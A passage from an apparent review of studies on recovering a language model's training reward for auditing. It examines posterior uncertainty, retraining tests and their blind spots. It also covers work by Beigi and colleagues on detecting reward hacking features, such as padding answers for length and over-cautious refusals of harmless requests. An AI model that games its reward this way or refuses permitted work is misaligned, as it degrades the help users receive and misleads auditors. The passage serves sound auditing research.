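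This kind of posterior narrows even if the statistical model behind it is wrong. Suppose the reward has a single weight with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the observer sees 100 pairs of responses in which only one response per pair contains a certain feature. If the trained model wrote the response with the feature in 73 pairs, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.22. If it wrote that response in 50 pairs, so that the feature doesn't predict which response it wrote, the standard deviation is about 0.20. The posterior in this example is narrower when the data conflict more evenly, whereas Bou and colleagues suggest that a widening posterior would reveal conflicting data or a wrong model.

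Their approximation can also hide ambiguity, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose swear words and exclamation marks always occur together in the data. The pairs then show how much the two features matter together but not how much each one matters. Under the same assumptions as before, the exact posterior would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.7, but the approximation gives about 0.2. An auditor might then be confident that the reward penalises exclamation marks, even though the data can't show this.

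It is also unclear what the extra rounds contributed. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the observer processes the pairs in one batch or in five. The difference between −196 and −897 must therefore come from additional data or from the approximation.

The posterior is more useful for detecting unusual text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected responses from the others fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier's output. They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and how far a text's features lie from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined, since both grow roughly with the square of the same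 features. An auditor can therefore use the variance to learn when a text is unlike the training data, but not whether the reward is right for texts that resemble that data.

### Retraining on the recovered reward

All four groups that tried to recover a training reward tested the recovered reward by using it to train the starting model again. If the new model behaved like the original trained model, they took this as evidence that the recovered reward was faithful or at least useful.

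Joselowitz and colleagues measured how often each model produced toxic text:

| | Starting model | Trained on known reward | Trained on recovered reward | Trained on reward recovered from a poor run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. The result for the larger model is much weaker evidence, because the known reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, and any reward with a weak effect would have come close to matching that.

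When Patel and colleagues retrained a model with 360 million parameters, it produced toxic text about 6% of the time with their method, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the known reward. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the known reward did. The reward from the first round led to broken text, such as the reply "Edit. And", which avoids toxic words only because it has almost no content. Their single-round version ranked pairs as accurately as the five-round version, so retraining can reveal problems that pairwise accuracy doesn't.

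Beigi and colleagues compared several ways of reproducing the trained model's behaviour. GPT-4 judged the responses against those of the original trained model, so 50% means that they were equally good:

| Method | Average known reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitating the trained model's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retraining on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
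| DPO, with the trained model's responses as preferred | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

DPO came slightly closer than the recovered reward without using a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues expected this, and they value the separate reward because they can examine its parts. But the result shows that reproducing the behaviour does not require the kind of explicit reward an auditor wants to read.

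In principle, retraining could be a very strong test. Suppose the original and retrained models used the same λ and starting model, and both fully maximized their training objectives. If they gave every response exactly the same probability, the log-ratio formula would imply that their rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt. In practice, the tests compare toxicity rates, average scores or a sample of responses, and many different rewards can produce similar results on these.

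The main gap is rare responses, where a test can miss errors in the recovered reward. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B almost 50% each, and a third answer, C, once in 100,000 responses. The known reward is 2.2 for A and 0 for both B and C. The recovered reward is correct for A and B but is 6 for C. With λ = 1, a model retrained on the recovered reward gives C in only 0.08% of its responses, which a test with a few hundred responses would probably miss. With λ = 0.25, a model retrained on the same reward gives C in about 99% of its responses, while one retrained on the known reward would almost always give A.

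A more demanding test would therefore be to retrain with a weaker penalty, from a different starting model, or on different prompts. This would help distinguish a reward that only reproduces the original result from one that also predicts the results of training on the known reward under other conditions.

### Separating intended from unintended features

Even perfect recovery would return only the reward that the developers used, including its flaws. For example, reward models often give higher scores to longer responses, and a language model can then learn to pad its answers, which is a form of reward hacking. The recovered reward would include the bonus for length, but an observer would still have to decide whether the developers wanted thorough answers or made a mistake.

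Beigi and colleagues go furthest in trying to answer this. They first divide the recovered reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each internal state of the reward network as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The final layer of the reward network is linear, so the reward is approximately a sum of contributions from these features. They then take 100 to 500 responses that people have labelled as hacked. They count a feature as a hacking feature if it raises the reward on these responses and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its overall average.

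They found 22 such features for excessive length, including needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. They found 19 for excessive caution, including standard refusals, hedging and stock phrases about safety. The combined contribution of the hacking features identified hacked responses with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward used in training. For excessive length, the features scored 0.88 and a simple rule based on length scored 0.79.

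They also retrained models with the hacking features removed or penalised. With an explicit penalty, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This practical benefit does not depend on having recovered the exact training reward.

The labelled examples supply the information about what to look for, although Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds these patterns without being told. If someone labelled long tutorials as hacked, the same calculation would mark useful detail as a hacking feature. The calculation can also miss a flaw that affects every response. If all the responses contain the same amount of padding, the padding's contribution on the hacked examples is no higher than average, so the calculation does not flag it. The researchers acknowledge that the need for labelled examples limits the method to known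 kinds of hacking.

The other studies bring in information about what people want by choosing to examine toxicity. That choice determines the prompts, the test of success, and sometimes the pairs or the failures. This is reasonable for someone who wants a better toxicity filter. For an auditor, though, the more the method depends on information about what people want, the harder it is to tell whether the result describes the model. A fair audit would first recover the reward from unselected pairs and only then use labels to judge it.

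None of these studies infers what the developers intended from their reward, which is the second step of the scheme. For a language model, the training environment in that step would be the prompts and responses the developers examined before they approved the model. If they read only English responses, their approval is little evidence of how they would want the model to respond in Welsh, even if an auditor has recovered the reward precisely for both languages.
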